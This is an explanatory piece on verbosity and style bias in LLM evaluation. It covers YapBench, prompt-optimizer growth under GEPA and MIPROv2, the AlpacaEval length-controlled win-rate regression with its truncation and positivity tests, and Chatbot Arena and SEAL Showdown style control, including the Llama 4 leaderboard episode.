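Fu and colleagues connect their result to earlier research on training, including *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2024), which investigated the correlation between length and reward in training on human feedback. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* also cites reports that direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, can make answers longer.

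That paper's own benchmark, YapBench, measures how much chat models write when a short answer would do. It has 304 prompts: 60 empty or vague messages that call for a brief acknowledgement or a request for clarification, 126 factual questions with a single short answer, and 118 requests for one line of code. The researchers wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters by which its response exceeds that answer, with a minimum of zero. For example, "Canberra" is enough to answer a question about Australia's capital, so a 208-character reply would score 200. The overall index is the average of the three groups' median scores.

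Median excess length varied by about an order of magnitude across the 76 models tested. Models tended to respond to vague messages with unrequested content, and on coding requests they added explanations and formatting around the one line the user needed.

YapBench measures finished models, so it can't show whether optimization made them verbose. Training on preferences is now routine, yet models vary widely in verbosity, which suggests that such training need not make a model long-winded. Uncertainty is another possible cause, and it could lengthen a model's answers even if no judge had rewarded length. The paper describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which longer answers were associated with signs of uncertainty and were often less accurate. In that study, GPT-4 used more words than necessary about half the time on some tasks, despite being asked to be concise.

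### Evidence from prompts

Prompts also grow during optimization, even when the scorer does not reward length. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) optimized prompts for GPT-4.1 on three tasks: answering questions from several documents, mathematics, and financial calculations. In each round, the method ran the current prompt on a whole set of examples and grouped the failures by type. Another language model, the optimizer, then revised the prompt using a report on those failures. The method scored prompts with task metrics such as accuracy, not with an LLM judge.

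The prompts tended to grow on all three tasks, even though the optimizer was instructed to prefer revising, merging or deleting rules over adding broad new ones. Performance on the separate examples used to choose the final prompt did not keep pace. On the document questions, most of the improvement came early, and the score then stayed fairly stable as the prompt kept growing. The mathematics score improved overall but fluctuated, and some later, longer prompts did worse than earlier ones. On the financial task, performance jumped after the first revisions and then largely levelled off.

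A likely explanation is that each round's report describes failures, and the easiest response to a failure is to add a new rule. A rule that is no longer needed causes no visible failure, so little prompts the optimizer to remove it. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues suggest that later additions may be redundant or too specific to the examples. They recommend choosing the prompt that performs best on separate examples instead of automatically taking the last one.

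Longer prompts can still require shorter answers. The starting prompt for the document questions had three brief instructions. One optimized version had ten, some a paragraph long, and raised test accuracy from 55.5 to 68.4 per cent. Its instructions included copying the shortest phrase that answered the question and keeping the justification to three sentences.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely tested optimizer that works in a similar way. GEPA runs a prompt on a small batch of tasks, and a language model reads the transcripts and feedback, then rewrites the prompt. If the revision does better on the batch, it joins a pool of candidates. In one example, GEPA began with a single sentence asking the model to produce a search query. The optimized prompt was several hundred words long, with sections on the query's purpose, lessons from earlier attempts, and examples.

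Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, an earlier optimizer that searches for instructions and worked examples together. MIPROv2 can lengthen a prompt by adding examples, whereas GEPA mostly adds written advice. GEPA improved overall performance by 13 per cent, against 5.6 per cent for MIPROv2. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found no clear lead across their three tasks. GEPA had the higher overall score with two of the four models they used as optimizers, and MIPROv2 did with the other two. Neither comparison isolates the effect of prompt length.

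*Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt, developed at Spotify, that turns a person's listening history into a written profile. LLM judges scored the profiles produced by seven successive versions of the prompt. Factuality rose from 7.70 to 8.57 out of 10 and coherence from 6.46 to 7.98. The longest prompt scored highest on both, but a shorter one scored highest on specificity. The versions also differed in their examples, tone and safety guidance, so length may not have caused either result.

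Fazelnia and colleagues then shortened the instructions with LLMLingua, a program that removes words carrying little information. Cutting them from about 6,800 tokens to 3,428 lowered factuality only from 8.66 to 8.61, and every output still had the required structure. At 1,803 tokens, factuality fell to 7.80 and only 73.1 per cent of outputs had that structure. About half the original prompt therefore contributed almost nothing to these two measures, but some of the rest was essential.

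An automated search using MIPROv2 and a related method produced a prompt of about 2,000 tokens, a third as long as the best handwritten one. It averaged 80.2 per cent across the evaluation measures. So searching for a better prompt doesn't always produce a longer one, even when LLM judges are among the evaluators. These lengths are for the prompts, not the profiles they produced.

### Shorter answers under exact-match scoring

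An optimizer can also make answers shorter if shorter answers score higher. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA to improve a one-line prompt for DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight reasoning model. The task was MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems with known answers. Exact matches with those answers determined 65 per cent of the score that guided the search. The rest depended on whether the model put its answer in the required format and whether the call succeeded.

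On 250 problems that GEPA had not used, average output fell from 1,104 to 727 tokens, including the model's internal reasoning, and accuracy rose from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent. The optimized prompt included an instruction to give only the final answer after reasoning. Exact matching gave no extra credit for an explanation, though an LLM judge might have. Each call was also limited to 4,096 tokens, so extra text could prevent the model from finishing.

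The token limit explains much of the improvement. With GEPA's prompt, 18 answers previously marked wrong were marked right, and 4 changed the other way. In 12 of the 18, the model had previously run out of tokens before answering. In the other six, it had found the right answer but written it in a form the scorer did not accept. Giummarra and colleagues found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematics. The prompt made the model better at satisfying the scorer. An instruction to elaborate does much the same with a judge that favours length, but GEPA's prompt also saved readers time.

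A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave a similar result, with accuracy rising from 82.8 to 90.4 per cent. Its average output fell from about 1,220 to 840 tokens. But GEPA had made the prompt much longer, which increased the input from about 163 to 1,414 tokens, so the total number of tokens per response rose by 63 per cent.

Exact scoring does not guarantee short answers. Giummarra and colleagues also tested DeepSeek on HotpotQA, where the scorer compares a short answer with the correct phrase and deducts marks for extra words. The baseline prompt produced 111 tokens on average. Two optimized prompts and a handwritten one produced between 153 and 218, and none significantly improved the score.

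The worst result came from SkillOpt, an optimizer that adds a document of advice to the prompt. It accepted an edit that encouraged fuller phrases, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" where "8,211" was enough. The edit gained 0.8 points on the 100 questions used for selection, but the resulting prompt lost 6.2 points on the test questions. SkillOpt had tried 20 edits on those 100 questions. The researchers estimated that the best of 20 useless edits would appear to gain about 8 points by chance, so a gain of 0.8 was no evidence of improvement.

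An optimizer can therefore accept wordier answers by chance, even when its scorer penalizes them. Chance could just as easily shorten the text, unless the optimizer proposes more additions than cuts. A judge's verbosity bias, by contrast, consistently favours longer text.

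## How the length-controlled win rate is computed

Verbosity bias pushes verdicts in a consistent direction, so an evaluator can estimate its effect and remove it from the score. The length-controlled (LC) win rate of Dubois and colleagues does this after judging, using the same judge, prompt and verdicts as the raw win rate. The only extra information it needs is the length of each answer.

### The counterfactual question

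Nobody can directly observe how a candidate model would have scored if its answers had been as long as the reference answers. Shortening its answers would damage them, and asking the model for shorter ones would test it on a different prompt.

A model can influence the verdict directly, through the quality of its answers, and indirectly, through their length. In statistical terms, length is a mediator, and the effect that remains when length is held fixed is the controlled direct effect. Dubois and colleagues estimate this effect with regression, a standard method for this kind of problem.

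The LC win rate treats the whole effect of length as unwanted, although people like longer answers too. In the older human data that the project describes on PyPI, annotators preferred the longer answer 64 per cent of the time when the two differed by more than 30 characters, compared with 68 per cent for the GPT-4 judge of the time. A rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with the majority of annotators 62.2 per cent of the time, not far below the rate for a single annotator. Some of that human preference presumably reflects useful content, which the LC win rate doesn't try to preserve. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation their method's assumption that people want answers compared at equal length.

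### The regression

For each comparison, the regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers the candidate's answer:

P(candidate wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The sum in the brackets is the log-odds of a win, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50 per cent, and positive values to more than that. The three terms are

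model term = θ_m − θ_b

length term = φ × tanh((candidate's length − reference's length) / s)

instruction term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

where m is the candidate model, b the reference model, x the instruction and s the standard deviation of the length differences.

The model term represents how strong the candidate is overall compared with the reference model. It is the same for every instruction.

The instruction term accounts for the reference model being better at some tasks than others. Each instruction has its own value of γ, which is high where candidates tend to beat the reference answer and low where they tend to lose. The difference in ψ determines how closely a candidate follows that pattern. The term is included to make the other estimates more precise by explaining some of the variation between instructions, not to correct a bias.

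The length term starts from the difference in length between the two answers. Dividing by s puts the difference in standard deviations. The formula does not subtract the average difference, so two answers of equal length still get a value of zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, then compresses the result into the range from −1 to 1. If s is 600 characters, the values are:

| Extra characters | Standard deviations | tanh |
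|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 600 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 1,200 | 2 | 0.96 |
| 1,800 | 3 | 0.995 |

The first 600 extra characters therefore count for much more than the next 600. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. The shape also caps the effect of length. With φ = 1.2, length can add at most 1.2 to the log-odds, which could raise an otherwise evenly matched candidate's win probability to no more than 77 per cent. The style control that LMSYS (2024) added to its public chatbot rankings is also a logistic regression with extra terms, but it scales the differences differently.

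### Fitting the coefficients

The first stage of the fit is a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard, which estimates γ for each of the 805 instructions with the difference in ψ fixed at 1. Dubois and colleagues then hold γ at those values and run a separate regression for each model to estimate its θ, φ and ψ. The reference model is always the same, so its θ and ψ can be set to zero.

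With 128 models, this makes 3 × 128 + 805 = 1,189 coefficients, estimated from 128 × 805 = 103,040 comparisons. Every model contributes to the estimate of γ, so it has plenty of data, but each model's φ depends on only 805 verdicts.

Dubois and colleagues fit each model separately so that adding a new one does not change the published scores of the others. Re-estimating γ each time would be slightly more accurate, but they did not think the gain justified constantly updating the leaderboard. The values of γ come from the original judge's verdicts, so an evaluator who switches to another judge should in principle re-estimate them.

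Dubois and colleagues fit the regression by minimizing cross-entropy, a measure of error that is largest for confident wrong predictions. They use L2 regularization, which adds a penalty proportional to the square of each coefficient and so pulls the coefficients towards zero. They guard against overfitting with cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the regression on four-fifths of the data and testing it on the rest. The truncation test shows why they put an additional weak penalty on φ.

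A separate φ for each model allows extra length to help some models more than others. But each model answers each instruction only once, so φ has to be estimated by comparing answers to different instructions. Suppose a model writes at length about subjects it knows well and briefly about the rest. Its longer answers will win more often because they are better, and the regression may attribute some of that success to length. The instruction term can't fully prevent this, because γ describes what is hard for models in general, not what this model knows. The correction would then remove some of the model's credit for real quality.

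### Setting the length term to zero

Once the coefficients are known, the evaluator drops the length term and averages the predictions over all the instructions:

LC win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

In this invented example, a candidate model answers a single instruction. Its model term is −0.5, so it is somewhat weaker than the reference model. The instruction suits it slightly, which adds 0.1 and brings the log-odds without length to −0.4. The candidate's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer, and the candidate's length coefficient φ is 1.2.

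length term = 1.2 × tanh(1) = 1.2 × 0.762 ≈ 0.91

predicted raw result = logistic(−0.4 + 0.91) = logistic(0.51) ≈ 63 per cent

length-controlled result = logistic(−0.4) ≈ 40 per cent

If this comparison is typical of the whole set, the candidate's raw win rate is about 63 per cent and its length-controlled win rate is about 40 per cent. It appeared to beat the reference model only because its answers were longer.

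The correction can also raise a score. If the same candidate had written answers one standard deviation shorter than the reference answers, the predicted raw result would be logistic(−0.4 − 0.91), or about 21 per cent. The LC result would still be 40 per cent, because only the length differs.

### Identity and symmetry

Dubois and colleagues designed the regression to keep two properties of the raw win rate. The reference model scores 50 per cent against itself (identity), and swapping the two models changes a win rate of w per cent to 100 − w per cent (symmetry).

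The identity property holds because every term is a difference. When the reference model is compared with itself, θ_b − θ_b, ψ_b − ψ_b and the difference in length are all zero, so the win rate is logistic(0) = 0.5.

Swapping the two models changes a win rate of p to 1 − p. The swap reverses the signs of the model and instruction terms and of the difference in length. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the length term changes sign too. The sum therefore goes from z to −z, and logistic(−z) = 1 − logistic(z). In the worked example, the raw win rate goes from 63 to 37 per cent and the length-controlled rate from 40 to 60 per cent. Removing the length term preserves this symmetry because the other two terms still change sign. The method can therefore be extended to other biases, such as a preference for lists, if their terms also change sign when the models are swapped.

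Simpler corrections often lose these properties. For example, if an evaluator divided the win rate by the ratio of the candidate's length to the reference's, a model that won 80 per cent of its comparisons with answers half as long as the reference's would score 160 per cent.

The regression can also predict the win rate between two models that the judge never compared. If two candidates have model terms of 0.2 and −0.4 against the same reference model, and the instruction term is ignored, the predicted win rate of the stronger over the weaker is logistic(0.6), or about 65 per cent. Dubois and colleagues used this method to predict the entire leaderboard with each model in turn as the reference.

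### Concise and verbose prompts

To test length gameability, Dubois and colleagues ran six models with the concise and verbose instructions described earlier and with no extra instruction. Each cell in the table gives the raw win rate and then the LC win rate, in per cent:

| Model | Concise, raw → LC | Standard, raw → LC | Verbose, raw → LC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
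| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the reference model, the gap between the concise and verbose scores shrank from 41.4 points to 9.7. For Mixtral it almost disappeared. Dubois and colleagues summarize the table with the standard deviation of a model's three scores after normalization, which fell from 25 to 10 per cent. The project's PyPI page gives a fall from about 21 to about 6 per cent, so the size of the improvement depends on the calculation.

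The correction steadied the other four models' scores much less. Claude 2.1's range narrowed from 15.2 to 12.1 points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's widened slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2. These models write short answers, so the correction raised all their scores, and a similar range is a smaller fraction of a higher score. On the log-odds scale, which allows a fairer comparison, the correction removed nearly 80 per cent of the movement for GPT-4 Turbo, about 40 per cent for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, a third for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and none for Alpaca.

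A prompt can therefore still affect a model's ranking. With standard prompts, the older GPT-4 led Claude 2.1 by 4.9 points on the LC win rate, but telling Claude to give as much detail as possible closed that gap. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's LC win rate ranged from 23 to 29 per cent depending only on the length requested.

Even with a perfect correction, the win rate would probably change somewhat, because a model told to be brief may leave out something the user needed, and a model told to elaborate may add something useful. The test includes no human judgments of the concise and verbose answers, so it can't separate these real changes in quality from leftover bias.

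### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Dubois and colleagues also needed to show that the LC win rate measures something people care about, because a score that ignored the answers would have no length gameability either. They compared it with Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into a rating for each model.

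Across 38 models on both leaderboards, the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two rankings, was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the LC win rate. Dubois and colleagues used a bootstrap, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data, to test whether the improvement could be due to chance. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence therefore suggests, but does not establish, that length control brings the ranking closer to human votes. Arena voters may also be swayed by length and style, and Dubois and colleagues call the site only a silver standard.

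Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found a lower correlation when they independently compared three benchmarks on 20 leading models in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. LC AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.908 with the Arena, slightly below MT-Bench at 0.913 and Arena-Hard at 0.941. Strong models are closer in ability than a sample of 38 that includes weak ones, so they are harder to rank correctly. Li and colleagues also created Arena-Hard, so they had an interest in the result.

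They argue that Spearman correlation is a poor measure for this purpose because it ignores the uncertainty in each score. Their alternative uses pairs of models that the Arena can separate with confidence. A benchmark gains a point if it confidently ranks a pair in the same order as the Arena, loses one if it confidently ranks them in the opposite order, and gets nothing if it can't separate them with confidence. LC AlpacaEval scored 81.2 per cent, compared with 89.1 for Arena-Hard and 26.1 for MT-Bench.

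The reference answers on the leaderboard average 2,049 characters. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140, and length control raised its score from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent and moved it up 20 places. A preference-trained version of Mistral, with the best of 16 answers kept for each instruction, averaged 2,616 characters. Its score fell from 34.9 to 30.0 per cent, and it dropped eight places. Openly released models trained on preferences lost the most, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with developers having exploited the judge's length bias. The pattern can't establish whether anyone did so deliberately, since ordinary selection using a biased judge's scores would produce it too.

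Best-of-n selection doesn't always depend on length. Another system on the leaderboard, Samba-CoE-v0.2, has entries with and without best-of-16. Selection lengthened its answers only from 1,469 to 1,578 characters. It raised the raw win rate by 5.2 points and the LC win rate by 3.9, so about three-quarters of the gain remained after the length correction.

### The truncation test

A developer who knows the formula could try to exploit it. Suppose the developer leaves a tenth of a model's answers intact, all about as long as the reference answers, and these win 80 per cent of the time. The developer cuts the rest to a few characters, and they lose. The raw win rate is then about 8 per cent. But nearly all the losses come from the cut answers, so a regression can attribute them to length and would predict a win rate close to 80 per cent for answers of equal length.

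Dubois and colleagues cut all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the rest and about as long as the reference answers. The raw win rate was 3.7 per cent. The regression gave 25.9 per cent without the extra penalty on φ and 12.2 per cent with it.

The penalty discourages the fit from attributing the model's losses to length. A large φ would fit the truncated data well, but a smaller φ with a lower θ can give a lower sum of fitting error and penalty. More of the poor performance then counts against the model. Dubois and colleagues found that the penalty was too weak to noticeably affect ordinary models.

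The corrected score was still more than three times the raw one, so the penalty reduced the problem without solving it. However, truncating answers would not have improved anyone's place on the leaderboard. The ordinary GPT-4 entries, whose answers are uncut, have LC win rates between 30.2 and 38.1 per cent, well above even the 25.9 per cent that the truncated answers scored without the penalty. Shortening only the answers most likely to lose might work better, but the experiment didn't test that.

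Dubois and colleagues also tested a simpler correction, which divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length. It was harder to exploit through truncation, adding 3.6 points to the raw score compared with the regression's 8.5. It did somewhat worse than the regression on correlation with the Arena (0.96 against 0.98) and on relative variation across the three prompts (15 per cent against 10). They preferred the regression partly for these results and partly because its output can be read as a win rate.

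### Models that always write longer answers

The regression can estimate the effect of length only if a model's answers vary in length relative to the reference answers, a requirement known in causal inference as the positivity assumption. The data should include some answers that are longer than the reference and some that are about as long or shorter. Otherwise the LC win rate is a prediction about a case the data doesn't cover.

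D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval does not check this assumption. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on four sets of preference data with five training methods. Their main measure was MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, and they also reported LC win rates.

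D'Oosterlinck and colleagues were suspicious of one result, from a run in which they trained the model to imitate answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. The model's answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters, and its LC win rate rose by 6.99 points, the second-largest gain of the 20 runs. But on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, its best checkpoint gained only 2.45 points and the average checkpoint 0.49. The run that did best on MixEval-Hard gained 7.65 points there and 5.08 on the LC win rate, while its answers grew by 520 characters. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that the imitating model may have violated the positivity assumption, which would make its LC win rate unreliable.

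This suspicion is reasonable, but other explanations are possible. The model had learned from GPT-4 Turbo, which was also AlpacaEval's judge, and judges tend to favour text like their own, although the AlpacaEval project says that training on the judge's outputs doesn't seem to matter much. The 1,883-character increase is also measured against the original Llama model's answers, not the reference answers, so it doesn't establish that nearly every answer was longer than its reference. Much longer answers didn't reliably score higher either, since in another run the answers grew by 12,669 characters on average and the LC win rate fell by 22.29 points.

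The formula itself shows what can go wrong. Suppose a candidate's answers are 1,500 characters longer than the reference answers on average, with a standard deviation of 500. If the differences follow a normal distribution, only about one of the 805 answers will be shorter than its reference. Most of the differences are between two and four standard deviations, where tanh goes only from 0.96 to 0.999. The length term is therefore almost the same for every comparison, and roughly equal to φ. Leaving the instruction term aside, the log-odds of a win are

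θ + φ

and the data reveal only the sum. If the sum is 0.8, the raw win rate is 69 per cent. The model might be slightly worse than the reference, with θ = −0.2 and φ = 1.0, in which case the LC win rate should be 45 per cent. Or length might have no effect, with θ = 0.8 and φ = 0, and the LC win rate should be 69. Both pairs of values fit the verdicts almost equally well.

Regularization then determines which of them the fit selects. If the fitting procedure penalized θ and φ equally, it would split the sum evenly, and the LC win rate would be about 60 per cent. The extra penalty on φ shifts more of the sum into θ and brings the result closer to 69 per cent. A model that is always longer would therefore keep much of its advantage from length, because the regression would count that advantage as quality. This is an inference from the formula, not a finding of either paper. If it is right,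 the penalty that limits the damage from truncation also weakens the correction for consistently verbose models.

The verbose column of the table partly checks whether the length correction is complete. Five of the six models had higher LC win rates with the verbose prompt than with the standard one, by between 0.9 points for Alpaca and 5.0 for Claude 2.1, while Mixtral's fell by 0.5. If the correction were complete and the extra detail worthless, the rates would be the same with both prompts. The gains could come from incomplete correction, useful extra detail, or both.

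The pattern across models gives the inference little further support. GPT-4 Turbo's verbose answers should be the most likely to exceed the reference answers in length, since the same model wrote both. Yet its LC win rate rose by only 1.6 points, while its raw win rate rose by 14.3. Its answers may have varied enough in length for the regression to work. The older GPT-4's LC win rate rose by 3.6 points, although its standard answers were little more than half as long as the reference answers, so its verbose ones may not have been longer than the reference. A milder form of the same problem could explain that gain. If the penalty makes φ too small, the regression also compensates too little for short answers, and a model's score rises as its answers approach the reference length.

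D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when its ordinary answers don't vary enough in length. This would provide data near the reference length for the regression. Comparing a model's short and long answers to the same instruction would also make it less likely that the effect of the model's knowledge of a subject is attributed to length. The evaluator would have to generate more answers, collect more verdicts, and assume that asking a model to be brief doesn't otherwise change how it answers.

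## Controlling for formatting and matching lengths

The LC win rate removes only the effect of length, so a model can still gain from headings, lists and bold text. In 2024 Chatbot Arena, a public voting site since called LMArena and Arena, introduced a correction for both length and formatting. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, called the correction style control.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

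Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise contests into ratings. Each model has a strength, β, and the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A wins) = logistic(β_A − β_B)

A logistic regression finds the model strengths that best fit the votes. The votes compare models with one another instead of with a fixed reference model, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more. Arena still uses this method, partly because it is easy to extend with extra features, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

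Style control is one such extension. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains, it adds four terms to the regression:

P(A wins) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is the difference between the two answers in length or in the number of markdown headers, lists or bold elements. Each γ measures how strongly the corresponding difference sways voters. The new β estimates how strong a model would be if both answers had the same style.

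The differences are relative:

z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

LMSYS then normalizes them so that the coefficients can be compared. AlpacaEval's tanh term uses the absolute difference in length instead, and the two measures can disagree a good deal. This table assumes a standard deviation of 150 tokens for AlpacaEval's measure:

| Lengths of A and B, in tokens | Relative difference, before normalization | AlpacaEval's measure |
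|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 520 and 500 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

LMSYS chose the relative difference because 20 extra tokens double a very short answer but barely change a long one. However, this measure also treats doubling a 1,000-token answer the same as doubling a 20-token one, even though the first adds fifty times as much text to read.

Arena also estimates one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each. This should help with models that always write longer answers than their opponents, because votes on other models help determine the coefficient. But it assumes that extra length helps every model equally, so a model that adds useful detail gets the same deduction as one that adds padding.

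### Length and markdown in the votes

LMSYS fitted the regression with different sets of features:

| Features controlled | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length affects votes far more than any kind of markdown does. If the features are normalized in the usual way, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length gives an otherwise evenly matched model logistic(0.249), or about 56 per cent, of the votes. The same advantage in lists gives it less than 51 per cent.

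The markdown coefficients fall by 45 to 72 per cent when the regression includes length. Heavily formatted answers tend to be long, so without a length term, the markdown coefficients include some of the effect of length.

Style control changed some ranks considerably. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 6th to 11th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Grok-2-mini fell furthest, from 6th to 18th. LMArena accounted for uncertainty in the scores when ranking models, so models could tie, and five shared 6th place before style control. A move of one or two places therefore means little, but these three models each moved at least five.

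Markdown affected some ranks more than one would expect from its small coefficients. Controlling for length alone moved GPT-4o-mini to 8th and Claude 3 Opus to 14th, and controlling for markdown alone moved them to 11th and 8th, respectively. This is partly because the markdown coefficients are larger when length is not controlled for. These models may also have differed from their rivals more consistently in formatting than in length.

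LMSYS introduced the analysis as an answer to users who wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The corrected ranking matched their impressions better, but this isn't an independent test of the correction, because those impressions prompted it.

### Tone, emojis and Llama 4

Style may include more than length and markdown. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji count and the tone of the answers to the regression. They instructed Gemini 2.0 Flash to ignore the user's messages and classify each chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

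Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, about the same as markdown headers. The coefficients were −0.026 for a neutral tone and −0.043 for a negative one. Emojis made almost no difference (−0.004), so voters seem to have responded more to cheerful wording than to the symbols.

Without any adjustment for which models wrote them, very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64 per cent of votes, and very negative answers beat negative ones in 65 per cent. Chen and colleagues think the result for very negative answers reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult. A regression with one coefficient for each tone can't allow for that, because it assumes that a tone has the same effect whatever the user asked for.

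When the controls included tone and emojis, Claude 3.7 rose in the ranking, while Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental dropped. The Llama model was already controversial because it had ranked high on the leaderboard when Meta launched Llama 4 but was not the model Meta released to the public.

In a statement on April 8, 2025, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. It added that Meta's interpretation of the leaderboard's policy did not match what LMArena expected from model providers. LMArena released more than 2,000 head-to-head results for public review, said it would add the public version of the model, and updated its policies to prevent similar confusion.

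LMArena's complaint was about disclosure. In a later post, it defended testing unreleased models under codenames and said that helping developers optimize for people's preferences was "a positive thing". Its rules allowed only publicly released models in the ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in September 2025 LMArena began marking the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until the public version had collected enough new votes.

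Meta's model was customized to appeal to people, so the case shows that human votes can also become a proxy score. The model's drop under sentiment control is consistent with its tone having won it some votes. But a regression on votes already cast can't establish what Meta changed, or how the same content would have done in a plainer tone. Arena had been correcting for length and markdown for months by then, but neither correction measured tone.

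### The default ranking

Style control is now the default for Arena's text leaderboard, and probably has been since August 2025 or earlier. On August 26, 2025, Arena announced that its leaderboard for models with web search would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking, because style affected votes differently there. This exception implies that style control was already the default elsewhere. The *Chatbot Arena* page on LLM Reference, an independent tracker, labels the style-controlled text ranking of October 28, 2026 as the default view. The changelog begins in July 2025 and gives no date for the switch.

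Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The style-control coefficients seem to change slowly. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found them fairly stable between April and July 2025, and the length coefficient in Chen and colleagues' analysis is close to the one from 2024.

Arena has since used the same method for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026, it began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each bias.

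### SEAL Showdown

Length was also strongly linked to winning on another leaderboard based on human votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally offers users a second answer from a different model and asks which they prefer. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20 per cent of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. These figures are raw, so they also reflect differences in quality between terse and wordy models.

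Scale AI uses the Bradley–Terry regression with terms for length, markdown, loading time and the model the user was already talking to. Its length feature is the raw difference in token counts, without Arena's division by the total or AlpacaEval's tanh. Each extra token therefore has the same effect on the log-odds, however long the answers already are.

Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Controlling for markdown alone raised OpenAI's o3, which often wrote without markdown, from 9th to 5th, but with all the controls together it returned to 9th. A model's rank can therefore depend heavily on which features the evaluator controls for.

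The public version of Llama 4 Maverick shared last place among the 13 entries in September 2025. That fits the suspicion that Meta's customized version had made the model look better than it was, but the evidence is weak because the public version was by then competing with newer models such as GPT-5.

Controlling for a feature can also remove credit for real improvements that accompany it, as the loading-time result illustrates. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because the wait suggested careful thought. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from 2nd to 7th. But extended thinking takes time and can also improve the answer, and Scale AI found that it did help on harder prompts, so the correction may have removed credit for better answers as well as for the wait.

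### Detail and quality go together

Length raises the same problem, because answers are often longer for a good reason. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality in ways the regression does not capture. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is likely to be both longer and better. Chen and colleagues and Scale AI give similar warnings about their own results.

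Suppose one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.10 to the log-odds of a win because voters like long answers, and another 0.15 because longer answers tend to contain better explanations. The regression includes length but not the quality of explanations, so its length coefficient is about 0.25. Controlling for length then removes the full 0.25, including the 0.15 that came from better explanations.

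The correction could also be too small. If models ramble when they don't know the answer, longer answers will often be worse, and the coefficient will understate how much voters like length.

If longer answers are usually better and voters also like length for its own sake, the ordinary score gives a wordy model too much credit and the style-controlled score gives it too little. Its true strength at equal style then lies between the two. LMSYS placed ChatGPT-4o first with and without the correction, so we can rank it without deciding how large the deduction should be, but GPT-4o-mini's position is much less certain.

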